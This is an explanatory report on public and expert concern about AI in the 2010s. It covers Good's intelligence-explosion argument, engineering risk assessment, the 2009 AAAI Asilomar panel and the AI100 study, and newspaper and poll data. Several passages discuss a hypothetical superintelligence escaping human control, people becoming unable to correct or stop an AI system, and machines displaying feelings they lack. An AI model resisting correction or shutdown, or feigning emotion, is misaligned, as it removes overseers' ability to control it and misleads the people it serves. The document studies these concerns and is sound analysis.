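# Public and expert concern about AI in the 2010s and the origins of AI risk assessment

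## What AI could do around 2010, and what assessing a risk means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or choosing a move in a game. In the 2010s, interest in AI spread beyond specialists. Journalists, pollsters, company founders and AI researchers began asking in public what it might do to jobs, courts and warfare, and whether people could keep control of it in the long run. Some of them also tried to work out how likely the bad outcomes were. AI risk assessment began with these attempts. It means identifying what could go wrong with AI, how likely it is and how bad it would be, so that someone can decide what to do.

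### Machines that learn from examples

In 2010 most AI in use did a single job, out of public view. Banks used it to flag suspicious card payments, and e-mail services used it to catch spam. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but no program could name the objects in an ordinary photograph nearly as reliably as a child could.

Many of these systems relied on machine learning. Instead of writing rules for spotting spam, a programmer collects thousands of messages that people have already labelled as spam or not, and runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model until its outputs match the labels. The model may then also sort new messages correctly. Deep learning is machine learning with artificial neural networks, in which layers of simple arithmetic units pass numbers forward to one another. During training, an algorithm works back from each error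 and slightly adjusts every connection in the direction that would have reduced the error. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers. The idea was decades old by 2010, but researchers had lacked enough labelled data and fast enough chips. Nobody writes down the rules that a machine learning system follows, so people can't simply read them to find out how it will behave in a case that the training data did not cover.

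The public first saw the new generation of AI systems in February 2011, when IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two of the greatest champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Watson made little use of deep learning. It searched a large store of text and combined the results of many separate scoring programs. It also answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities", a mistake a human champion would be unlikely to make.

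The ImageNet contest of the following year, 2012, changed researchers' minds. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network whose top five guesses missed the right label for about 15 per cent of the test pictures, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company with almost nothing to sell, for a reported $400 million or more. DeepMind's best-known result at the time was a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. Go has far too many positions for the brute-force search that had won at chess, and many specialists had expected such a win to take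 another decade.

### Narrow AI, general AI and the intelligence explosion

AlphaGo was narrow AI, meaning AI that is competent at only one task or a few. It could not drive a car or answer a letter. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, describes general AI as machines that match or beat human cognitive abilities over a wide range of tasks. Survey researchers tend to use the term "high-level machine intelligence", which they define differently from one survey to the next. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, a sense that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made familiar. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests defining it as intelligence at least as far above the cleverest human as the cleverest human is above a mouse.

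People worried about such machines long before any existed. The chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) begins in 1863 with a writer who signed himself Cellarius and thought that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should feel "greatly humbled" as a species even if they kept thinking machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments.

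The argument that later writers kept returning to is by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. With one inference that Chalmers spells out, it runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer of machines than people are.
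3. People designed the first such machine. A better designer can produce something better than people's best, and so something better than itself.
4. Its successor can do the same, and so can the successor's successor. Machine intelligence climbs with each generation and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good called this the "intelligence explosion" and concluded that after the first ultraintelligent machine people would never need to invent anything else, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes it.

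Chalmers recast the reasoning as a chain of claims that a critic can dispute one at a time. The first is that AI at the level of an average human will exist within centuries. The second is that AI above the level of any human will follow within decades, and the third is that superintelligence will follow within decades of that. Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention.

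The argument depends heavily on the jump to superintelligence. A machine's ability to design a better machine does not establish how much better the new one will be. If every generation improves on its parent by 10 per cent, thirty generations multiply the starting level more than seventeenfold. But if the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. The argument also requires intelligence to be measurable and comparable across systems. Chalmers assumes this for simplicity but grants that a critic might reject it.

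In 1965, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Good's article, now often cited as a warning, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

### The worries of the decade

Most public worry in the 2010s was about nearer-term problems. People worried that machines might take jobs, that automated decisions about bail, loans or hiring might treat some groups unfairly, and that armies might let weapons select their own targets. An AI system might also cause an accident, meaning unintended harm, or someone might misuse one to do harm on purpose. Another concern was loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes. Writers who connect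 AI with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, are usually thinking of loss of control to a superintelligence.

These worries overlap. Pueyo objects that the literature treats a hostile superintelligence as a programming failure, and offers a thought experiment in which the programming works perfectly. Competing firms hand their decisions to AI that serves the market exactly as designed, the firms that grow fastest survive, and wages and dividends both shrink towards zero. The scenario is not a forecast, because it assumes away nearly all political and technical constraints, but it shows why economic harm and loss of control are hard to treat as separate risks.

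### How engineers assess a risk

To an engineer, the items on that list are hazards. A hazard is a source of possible harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with the example of crossing an ocean. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, because the ship is a safeguard. Adding safeguards reduces the risk, but never to zero. Awareness is also a safeguard, so a hole in the road around the corner poses less risk to a driver who knows about it.

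For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a table in which each row lists a scenario, its likelihood and its severity, and the risk is the whole table. Suppose a factory plans to install a robot arm, and its engineers find two things that could go wrong over the arm's working life.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Loss | Likelihood × loss |
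|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper jams and stops the line | 1 in 2 | £4,000 | £2,000 |
| The battery starts a fire that destroys the empty building | 1 in 10,000 | £20 million | £2,000 |

The jam and the fire have the same value in the last column. Kaplan and Garrick think it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because that definition equates a frequent nuisance with a rare catastrophe. A firm with £1 million in the bank can easily absorb the loss from the jam but cannot survive the fire.

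The American military's safety standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), uses a grid to rate risk instead of multiplying likelihood by severity. Assessors put each hazard into one of four severity categories, from catastrophic to negligible, and into a likelihood band, then look up the risk level. A briefing from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, gives example bands from an earlier edition, in which "frequent" means a probability above 1 in 10 and "remote" means one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. On the 2012 grid, a remote catastrophe ranks as serious, which is higher than the medium rating for a frequent but negligible loss.

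The firm then has to decide which risks to reduce. Suppose sprinklers costing £500 would cut the chance of losing the building to 1 in 100,000, saving £1,800 on average, while a sturdier gripper costing £1,500 would halve the chance of a jam, saving £1,000. The firm buys the sprinklers and accepts the risk of jams, because only the sprinklers save more than they cost.

Where people could die, regulators add limits. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A tolerable risk is one that society will live with for some benefit, as long as someone is properly controlling it. If a risk is unacceptable, the operator must act almost regardless of cost, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Kaplan and Garrick say that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people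 accept an option together with its costs, benefits and risks. An assessment of AI on this basis would also have to consider the risks of not building it, which were Good's concern in 1965.

### When the event has never happened

The factory could estimate likelihoods from maintenance logs and insurers' records. No such records exist for an unprecedented catastrophe, and even a long run of successes helps less in estimating its likelihood than one would think.

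The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates by people at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 flights and management at 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch daily for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 earlier missions had flown without such a loss, which had a 79 per cent chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely before those missions should afterwards have favoured the managers' estimate by only about 56 to 44.

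Feynman found better evidence in similar machines and near misses. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed. On previous shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters. The design did not allow for erosion, so this was a warning, but officials took the shuttle's survival as a sign of safety.

An analyst can also leave out a scenario altogether. Kaplan and Garrick propose a final row in the table for everything that nobody has thought of. The analyst estimates its probability like any other, starting from the fact that no such event has occurred yet. This at least lets people argue over a number instead of a vague complaint that the analysis is incomplete. Garrick still later called incompleteness the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out above all others.

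A very small number brings its own difficulty, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out with the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth as their test case. When a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

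P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The assumed rate of flaws is, if anything, low. One statistical model estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if they were scrutinised as closely as papers in top journals. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that doubt about an argument might just as well lower the estimate, and reply that an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall. A second, independent argument reduces the added risk, because both arguments would have to fail. If the original estimate is 10 per cent, allowing for a flawed argument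 barely changes it.

Price argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. For a technology that threatens the human species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, based on commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights. By Ord and colleagues' arithmetic, if an argument that a technology is safe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the technology can meet that standard only if the chance of disaster would be below 1 in 10,000 when the argument is flawed. An obvious objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a bad enough outcome. Price considers the objection reasonable but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are very far from tiny, a reply that depends on those claims being sound.

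Engineers in other industries would calculate such a probability from the parts of a system. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first to do this on a large scale. It used fault trees, which are diagrams that break one bad outcome into the events that must combine to cause it. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain why this method works poorly for AI. It requires analysts to list in advance the ways a system may fail, but an AI system such as a large language model works in open-ended surroundings, follows a logic that nobody can readily inspect, and can fail in ways that hide the error. They find no consensus in 2026 on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, although European and Californian rules already call for risk assessments.

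An analyst who has neither failure counts nor a parts list has to use expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for probabilities or dates in a structured way and combining their answers. Kaplan and Garrick would accept this, because they define probability as a degree of belief and see its whole purpose as coping with a lack of data. Still, the estimates from the two groups that Feynman compared differed by a factor of a thousand, even though their own agency had been flying the vehicle for almost five years.

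## The AI researchers' panel of 2008 to 2009 and the hundred-year study

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2008. Some technologists were promising a paradise of intelligent machines, and others feared losing control of them. Horvitz thought that AI researchers would eventually have to give their own assessment. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University recruited a panel of 25 leading AI researchers, including themselves as chairs.

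AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, up to human-level ability and beyond, and to respond to fears about loss of control. The terms of reference mention Good's intelligence explosion and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote of a coming "singularity", when people create machines cleverer than themselves and change becomes so fast that the human era ends. AAAI also asked the panel to consider economic, legal and ethical problems, and whether to adopt guidelines for research or policies to limit what autonomous systems do.

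The panel split into three working groups. David McAllester, of the research institute TTI-Chicago, chaired the group on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe led one on the nature and timing of potentially disruptive advances, and David Waltz led one on ethics and law. After several months of e-mails and phone calls, 19 members met in private on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

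### The comparison with 1975

Molecular biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the new technique of moving genetic material between organisms. They had already halted some experiments for fear of biohazards, and the meeting's guidelines let the research continue. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) admit that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is a fabulous place to reflect. But they also liked the association with the biologists, whose aim of social responsibility they shared, and they wanted to write something as crisp and readable as the 1975 report.

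They saw no further similarity. The biologists had suddenly faced a new power and met soon after a moratorium, whereas AI had advanced gradually, and people in the field openly called its pace disappointing. Some panel members thought the urgency came from non-experts, at a time when *The Singularity is Near* was about to be made into a film.

The public read about the meeting before the panel published anything. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a *New York Times* story of 25 July 2009, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", and a *New Scientist* story two days later, "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?" The *Times* story, which the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reprinted, begins with computer scientists who are "impressed and alarmed" and are debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of control. It reports further down that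 the researchers generally discounted a centralised superintelligence. They were more worried about criminals using a speech synthesiser that could pass for a person, and they agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would.

Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the reporter that the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amount of data collected about people's lives. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, advised scientists to talk to the public early, before the two sides settled into fixed positions as they had over genetically modified food.

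### What the interim report concluded

Horvitz and Selman published their interim report in August 2009, and it was calmer than the headlines. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. McAllester's group suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

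The panel still asked for research on control, and its members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would help to prevent surprises. Some also wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could establish how likely each version was. A reader of *The Singularity*, a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009), showed why the definition matters. If intelligence means the range of problems that a machine can solve given unlimited time, no computer can design a more intelligent one, because the designer could simulate the new machine step by step. An explosion is possible only if intelligence includes speed, or something else that simulation does not automatically provide.

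For the nearer term, Horvitz and Selman list research on protecting privacy, on passing control smoothly between people and machines, and on systems that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. They also describe malicious software that might study a person or organisation for a long time and then secretly do costly damage. They knew of no such attack but recommended work on defences before any evidence of one appeared.

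The panel was more cautious about malware than about superintelligence, although neither danger had yet materialised. The difference was reasonable, because computer viruses already existed in 2009 and anybody could imagine a cleverer one, while nobody could trace the steps from existing software to a machine beyond human control. That made superintelligence harder to assess, but not necessarily unlikely.

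The group on ethics and law asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused harm that nobody had foreseen, especially if it was choosing a medical treatment or a military target. It also discussed machines that display feelings they do not have. Horvitz had built such a system himself. Its on-screen face answered "Oh no, sorry to hear that" when a mother reported that her child had diarrhoea.

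### The missing rationale

Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the reasons for scientists' comfort, but their report contains almost none of them. It also has no dates, no probabilities and no count of how many members agreed, even though the panel's terms of reference included timing. Horvitz and Selman answered Kaplan and Garrick's question about likelihood only with "low". The chairs called their report interim, but AAAI's page on the panel has only that report and a set of briefing slides.

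Readers who took AI risk seriously noticed the gap, and one wrote to McAllester to ask whether anyone had begun to share the rationale. McAllester replied that the wording had wide support, but that he personally would not dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades and was doing everything he could to bring one about.

McAllester had already explained to Fortnow that he expected two milestones. At the first, people would converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help lines became helpful. At the second, a computer would turn itself into a better computer and then repeat the process. McAllester would not commit to a date, but he thought it could happen within a couple of decades and was certain it would happen eventually. Fortnow disagreed because he thought human self-awareness and reasoning were beyond any machine. Several of his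 readers asked him what exactly a machine would lack.

The chair of the group on control, which had proposed reassuring the public, was therefore more worried than the group wanted the public to be. His view doesn't strictly contradict the report's, because an outcome can be unlikely and still too serious to dismiss. But a reader of the report would have been unlikely to guess that he held it.

Horvitz was ambivalent too. When an interviewer asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, adding that views were mixed and that he had mixed feelings himself. He did argue that expecting a virtual receptionist to grow into something that takes over the world is like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 by itself. That is a persuasive argument against a receptionist program improving itself, but a weaker one about the field as a whole, because only 70 years separated the Wright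 brothers' kite tests in 1899 from the first 747 flight in 1969.

The report comes closest to giving a rationale when it remarks on AI's slow progress. If AI had disappointed its own researchers for decades, there was little reason to expect an intelligence explosion soon. This argument is sensible, but it is much weaker as a reason to think an explosion unlikely at any time, and it assumes that the pace of progress would stay the same. NASA officials had taken similar reassurance from the shuttle's record before the *Challenger* disaster.

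AAAI later surveyed 475 AI researchers for a report of March 2025, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, and 76 per cent thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question covered only one route to general AI, and the answers date from before the advances of 2026. Still, outsiders can examine who replied and how the question was worded, which they could not do with the panel's "overall" scepticism.

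### Five years later

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2014, Selman recalls that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and members had found them alarmist. Five years later, he reports, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman's main reason is that machines had begun to see and hear. For half a century, researchers had written programs for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but nothing could do so reliably. According to Selman, even Stanley, the robot car that Sebastian Thrun's team raced across the desert in 2005, drove more or less blind. Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to decades of existing techniques, making many of them useful.

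Selman attributes the speed of the change partly to deep learning, which finally had enough data and computing power, partly to data from large crowds of people, which helped machines learn human concepts, and partly to investment by Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale new to the field. He concedes in an aside that researchers had not predicted the success of deep learning and that many had abandoned neural networks. This concession weakens the 2009 reassurance more than anything else in the slides. The panel had relied on its members' sense of how fast AI was moving, but the same community failed to foresee the biggest change in its field, which was under way within about three years.

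Selman did not think that machines were close to understanding everything they perceived. He borrowed an example from Oren Etzioni, a fellow panel member: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person knows at once that "it" refers to the table, but a program needs common sense about balls and tables to work this out. Selman was well placed to judge his colleagues' views, but his "good fraction" was an impression and did not come from a poll.

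By this time Selman also saw a practical difference from 1975. The biologists' experiments had put researchers and the population at immediate risk, which physical containment greatly reduced. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they could hardly restrict the underlying technology, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed the rest. Selman thought it more promising to build safeguards into the systems. These could be provable limits on a system's behaviour, or separate AI modules that monitor a running system. Provable limits are hard to achieve because a proof needs a description of the system's surroundings, and an AI system may meet surroundings that nobody has described.

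### A study meant to last a century

Horvitz had decided that one panel working for one year could not settle such questions. Early in 2014 he proposed to Stanford University a programme that would assess AI every five years for at least a century. Stanford accepted, and the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, began that December. A standing committee with rotating members chooses the questions for each round and recruits a new study panel to answer them. Repeating the study helps risk assessment because each panel can check the previous panel's expectations.

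*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), a memo that framed the project, proposes 18 topics, including privacy, warfare, criminal uses and the use of machine learning to sway voters by stealth. One topic is how well people have predicted advances in AI in the past. Another is loss of control, which Horvitz discusses without the confidence expressed in 2009. He asks whether a dangerous superintelligence is possible, how it might arise and what could make it less likely. He writes that studies might calm people by showing that the feared outcomes cannot happen, or else guide efforts to prevent them.

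Horvitz still expected the harm from delays in using AI, in hospitals for example, to outweigh the concerns that some people had voiced, and he worried that premature fear might slow or stop valuable research. He thought anxieties needed an answer "even if they are unwarranted". He and Thomas Dietterich, who had also taken part in the Asilomar meeting, made their case to fellow computer scientists in a 2015 article.

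AI100's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016. Grosz and Stone (2018) recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the committee had expected several years to prepare it, but press coverage of AI had been rising since 2009 and public interest forced it to work faster. Peter Stone, who had been on the AAAI panel, chaired a study panel of 17. They looked 15 years ahead at eight areas of life in North American cities, from transport to entertainment, and left out military uses because of this urban focus.

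Stone's panel found no reason to worry that AI posed an imminent threat to humankind. This was easy to defend, because people who took superintelligence seriously, including Chalmers, mostly placed it decades away. The panel had also decided in advance to give little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. That rule may give a sober picture of what is most likely, but it is a poor way to assess catastrophes, because it would discount nearly all warnings about them.

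The 2016 report was not an independent check on the 2009 one either. At least three of its authors, Stone, Etzioni and Sarit Kraus, had belonged to the AAAI panel, as had Barbara Grosz, who chaired the standing committee. They were experts, but people who bring the same assumptions to both reports may repeat the same mistake, so the second report adds less assurance than the independent argument that Ord and colleagues had in mind.

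The assumption that AI had to be built separately for each task turned out to be wrong. The 2016 panel wrote that each AI application takes "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". Grosz and Stone added in 2018 that a general-purpose AI, which could be put into any device to make it more intelligent, "remains science fiction". They reasoned that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms, so people are wrong to infer one skill from the other. This fairly described the systems of the time. Eight years later, Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, who chaired AI100's latest panel, said that since 2021 general-purpose AI tools had gone from speculation to everyday reality for millions of people (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

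The second report, in 2021, focused on harms that AI was already causing. The news site GeekWire lists faked images and videos, online bots that manipulate opinion, biased algorithms, and systems that invade privacy by combining data from several sources.

A larger change of emphasis came in 2024, when four people who had founded or led AI100 set out ten priorities in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024). The tenth calls for methodical scrutiny of catastrophic outcomes, including engineered pathogens and "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". They want researchers to simulate such threats in advance, and laws that would keep powerful systems out of use until they meet standards of due diligence. Three of the four, Horvitz, Stone and Sheila McIlraith, had served on the panel whose interim report advised telling the public how unlikely such outcomes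 were. The 2024 paper still gives no probability, but it recommends investigating the danger, where the panel had recommended reassuring the public.

Wooldridge's panel of 12 published the third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarizes its main findings, several of which bear on what the AAAI panel had discussed at Asilomar. Cybersecurity, where Horvitz and Selman had recommended preparing for attacks before there was evidence of any, is now a major area of risk. Military AI, which the 2016 report had left out, has become a transformative force in active conflicts. Wooldridge's panel also finds that AI risks once seen as "pure science fiction" are now emerging.

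The 2009 researchers therefore predicted misuse well, where they could extend a danger they already knew, but were much worse at predicting the pace of their own field. The 2026 panel is less confident about predicting that pace. Its members write that few people predicted even five years ago where AI would be today, and that if the current pace holds, the next five years should surprise everyone just as much.

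## What newspapers and the public worried about

Horvitz also tried to quantify the public interest that had forced AI100 to hurry. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) measured the *New York Times*'s coverage of AI over thirty years. They used the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion because polls about AI were recent and no other collection of texts for a general audience went back so far.

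### Thirty years of one newspaper

Fast and Horvitz started with every article the *Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000. They chose paragraphs because a single sentence often lacks context, and someone skimming a whole article may miss the relevant passage.

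They then hired readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three people independently read each paragraph, and each earned 15 cents per paragraph. Readers rated how closely the paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, both on five-point scales. Readers also marked which of eight hopes and seven concerns it expressed. The concerns were loss of control, job losses, military uses, machines without ethics, a harmful singularity, harmful merging of people with machines, and slow progress in AI.

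Fast and Horvitz drew up this list with the AAAI panel and AI100 in mind. They mention biased decisions and surveillance in their introduction, but the list includes neither, so their results cannot show whether either worry grew.

Finally, Fast and Horvitz discarded paragraphs that readers thought had little to do with AI, and grouped the rest by article and year. An article counted as raising a concern if at least one of its paragraphs did. They divided the number of articles raising each concern in a year by the number of AI articles that year, so that a concern would not seem to grow just because the newspaper was writing more about AI.

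### How many readers had to agree

The three readers often disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed a concern, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many ticks a paragraph needed to count. They tested the possible rules on one concern, military uses. They judged for themselves whether each paragraph ticked by at least one reader expressed the concern, then calculated each rule's precision (the share of the paragraphs it accepts that express the concern) and recall (the share of the paragraphs expressing the concern that it accepts). The last column below applies their figures to 100 ticked paragraphs, 81 of which would express the concern.

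| Ticks required | Precision | Recall | Result for 100 ticked paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 1.00 | Accepts all 100, including 19 false alarms |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.59 | Accepts 48, all genuine, and loses 33 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.18 | Accepts 15, all genuine, and loses 66 |

Fast and Horvitz required only one tick to count a concern as present, because a stricter rule would have missed four in ten genuine mentions and some concerns were already rare. Loss of control, for example, came up only 231 times in thirty years, in fewer than 3 per cent of the paragraphs they collected.

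In the first row, the rule requiring one tick was bound to score a recall of 1.00, because the test left out any paragraph that all three readers missed. Fast and Horvitz acknowledge in a footnote that their figure overstates true recall. They also checked only military uses, which are fairly easy to recognise. Precision may well be lower for loss of control, because it is harder to say whether an article about a computer that nobody quite understands belongs in that category. Even at a precision of 0.81, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be false alarms.

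If readers raised the same number of false alarms per hundred AI articles in every period, a real increase would look smaller than it was. False alarms could create a false increase only if they became more common in recent articles, and a single test on a different concern cannot rule that out. The small counts are a bigger problem. Suppose readers found that 3 in 100 articles mentioned loss of control in an early period and 10 in 100 did later. The share appears to have more than tripled, but if readers missed two early articles that mentioned it, the share only doubled.

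### What the *Times* printed

Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when the industry failed to deliver on its promises and investment dried up, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz note that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and the newspaper's front-page story about the Asilomar meeting, but they do not claim to know the cause.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The ratio is a poor measure of the strength of feeling, because an article counted as optimistic if its average rating was even slightly above the middle of the scale. Readers agreed only 70 per cent of the time on whether a piece was optimistic or pessimistic.

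Coverage was mostly optimistic, but several fears became more common. The share of AI articles that mentioned fears of losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worry about machines without ethics also grew, and worry about jobs rose sharply in the last few years, while predictions that AI would make work easier became rarer. Hopes for AI in medicine and education grew too. Complaints about slow progress had peaked in 1988.

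The newspaper's index terms show how ideas about AI changed. The terms most closely tied to AI articles included "space weapons" in the late 1980s, "chess" in the late 1990s and "search engines" in the late 2000s. Between 2010 and 2015 they included both "driverless vehicles" and "doomsday". Fast and Horvitz had only short abstracts for the years before 1986, and the 40 that mentioned AI were too few to break down by year. One from the early 1980s already expressed concern that AI would put people out of work.

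### Asking people directly

The European Commission asked the public about robots in its Eurobarometer surveys, which use face-to-face interviews in every member state. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel combined the surveys from March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017, which covered 80,396 people aged 15 or over in 27 countries.

Interviewers began by describing a robot as a machine that helps people in everyday tasks "without constant guidance or instruction", such as a kind of co-worker on the factory floor, a robot cleaner, or a search and rescue machine. Few people who had just heard this would have been thinking of weapons. The description probably made the answers more favourable, but it cannot easily explain a decline, because people heard it in every round.

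People's views of robots became slightly less favourable between 2012 and 2017. Gnambs and Appel combined three questions into a score from 0 to 9: whether people had a positive or negative view of robots, whether robots are good for society because they help people, and whether they are necessary for hard or dangerous jobs. The average fell from 6.2 in 2012 to 6.0 in 2014 and 5.8 in 2017, which was still on the favourable side. Comfort with having a robot assist you at work, also scored from 0 to 9, fell much further, from 5.1 to 4.2, and nearly all of the drop came after 2014. People were even less comfortable with robot surgeons and driverless cars, but their feelings about those improved slightly.

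Gnambs and Appel expected blue-collar workers, whose jobs seemed most exposed, to be more hostile to robots than office workers. They were only slightly more hostile, so unease about robots and work seems to have extended well beyond the people with most reason to fear for their jobs.

The Commission also asked people whether they agreed with several statements. Juretzki's *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*, a set of Commission slides, gives the 2014 results and the change since 2012. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) gives results from a spring 2024 survey of 26,415 people and the change since 2017.

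| Share of Europeans who agreed | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots need careful management | 91% | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| Robots are good for society because they help people | 76% | 72% | 68% | 63% |
| Robots steal people's jobs | 70% | 70% | 72% | 66% |

By 2017 the statements referred to "robots and artificial intelligence" instead of robots alone, so the middle of the table compares slightly different questions. Still, the belief that robots take jobs hardly changed while approval of robots fell. Most Europeans already held that belief before the decade's best-known warnings about automation, including the 2013 estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk. The statement about the need for careful management drew the most agreement, but it is a weak measure of worry, since someone could also say that electricity needs careful management.

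In the 2014 round, 82 per cent of people with experience of robots had a positive view of them, against 60 per cent of those without, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. This doesn't prove that experience changed anyone's mind, because people who like robots are also likelier to buy or work with one. Gnambs and Appel suggest an alternative from psychology, that when something promises both good and harm, people give more weight to the harm as it gets closer. Their falling scores fit this account better than the idea that people grow fonder of robots as they get used to them.

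Americans seemed gloomier when the subject was work. In May 2017 the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 adults to imagine robots and computers doing many of the jobs now done by people. Seventy-two per cent were worried and 33 per cent were enthusiastic. Pew asked about each feeling separately, and some people had both.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked about a wider range of dangers in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the study in June 2018, using a panel that people choose to join and correcting for who joins. Eighty-two per cent agreed with the statement about careful management, which Zhang and Dafoe borrowed from the European survey. They also asked what high-level machine intelligence would mean for humanity, defining it as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than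 the median person does today. Thirty-four per cent expected a bad outcome, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and 26 per cent expected a good one.

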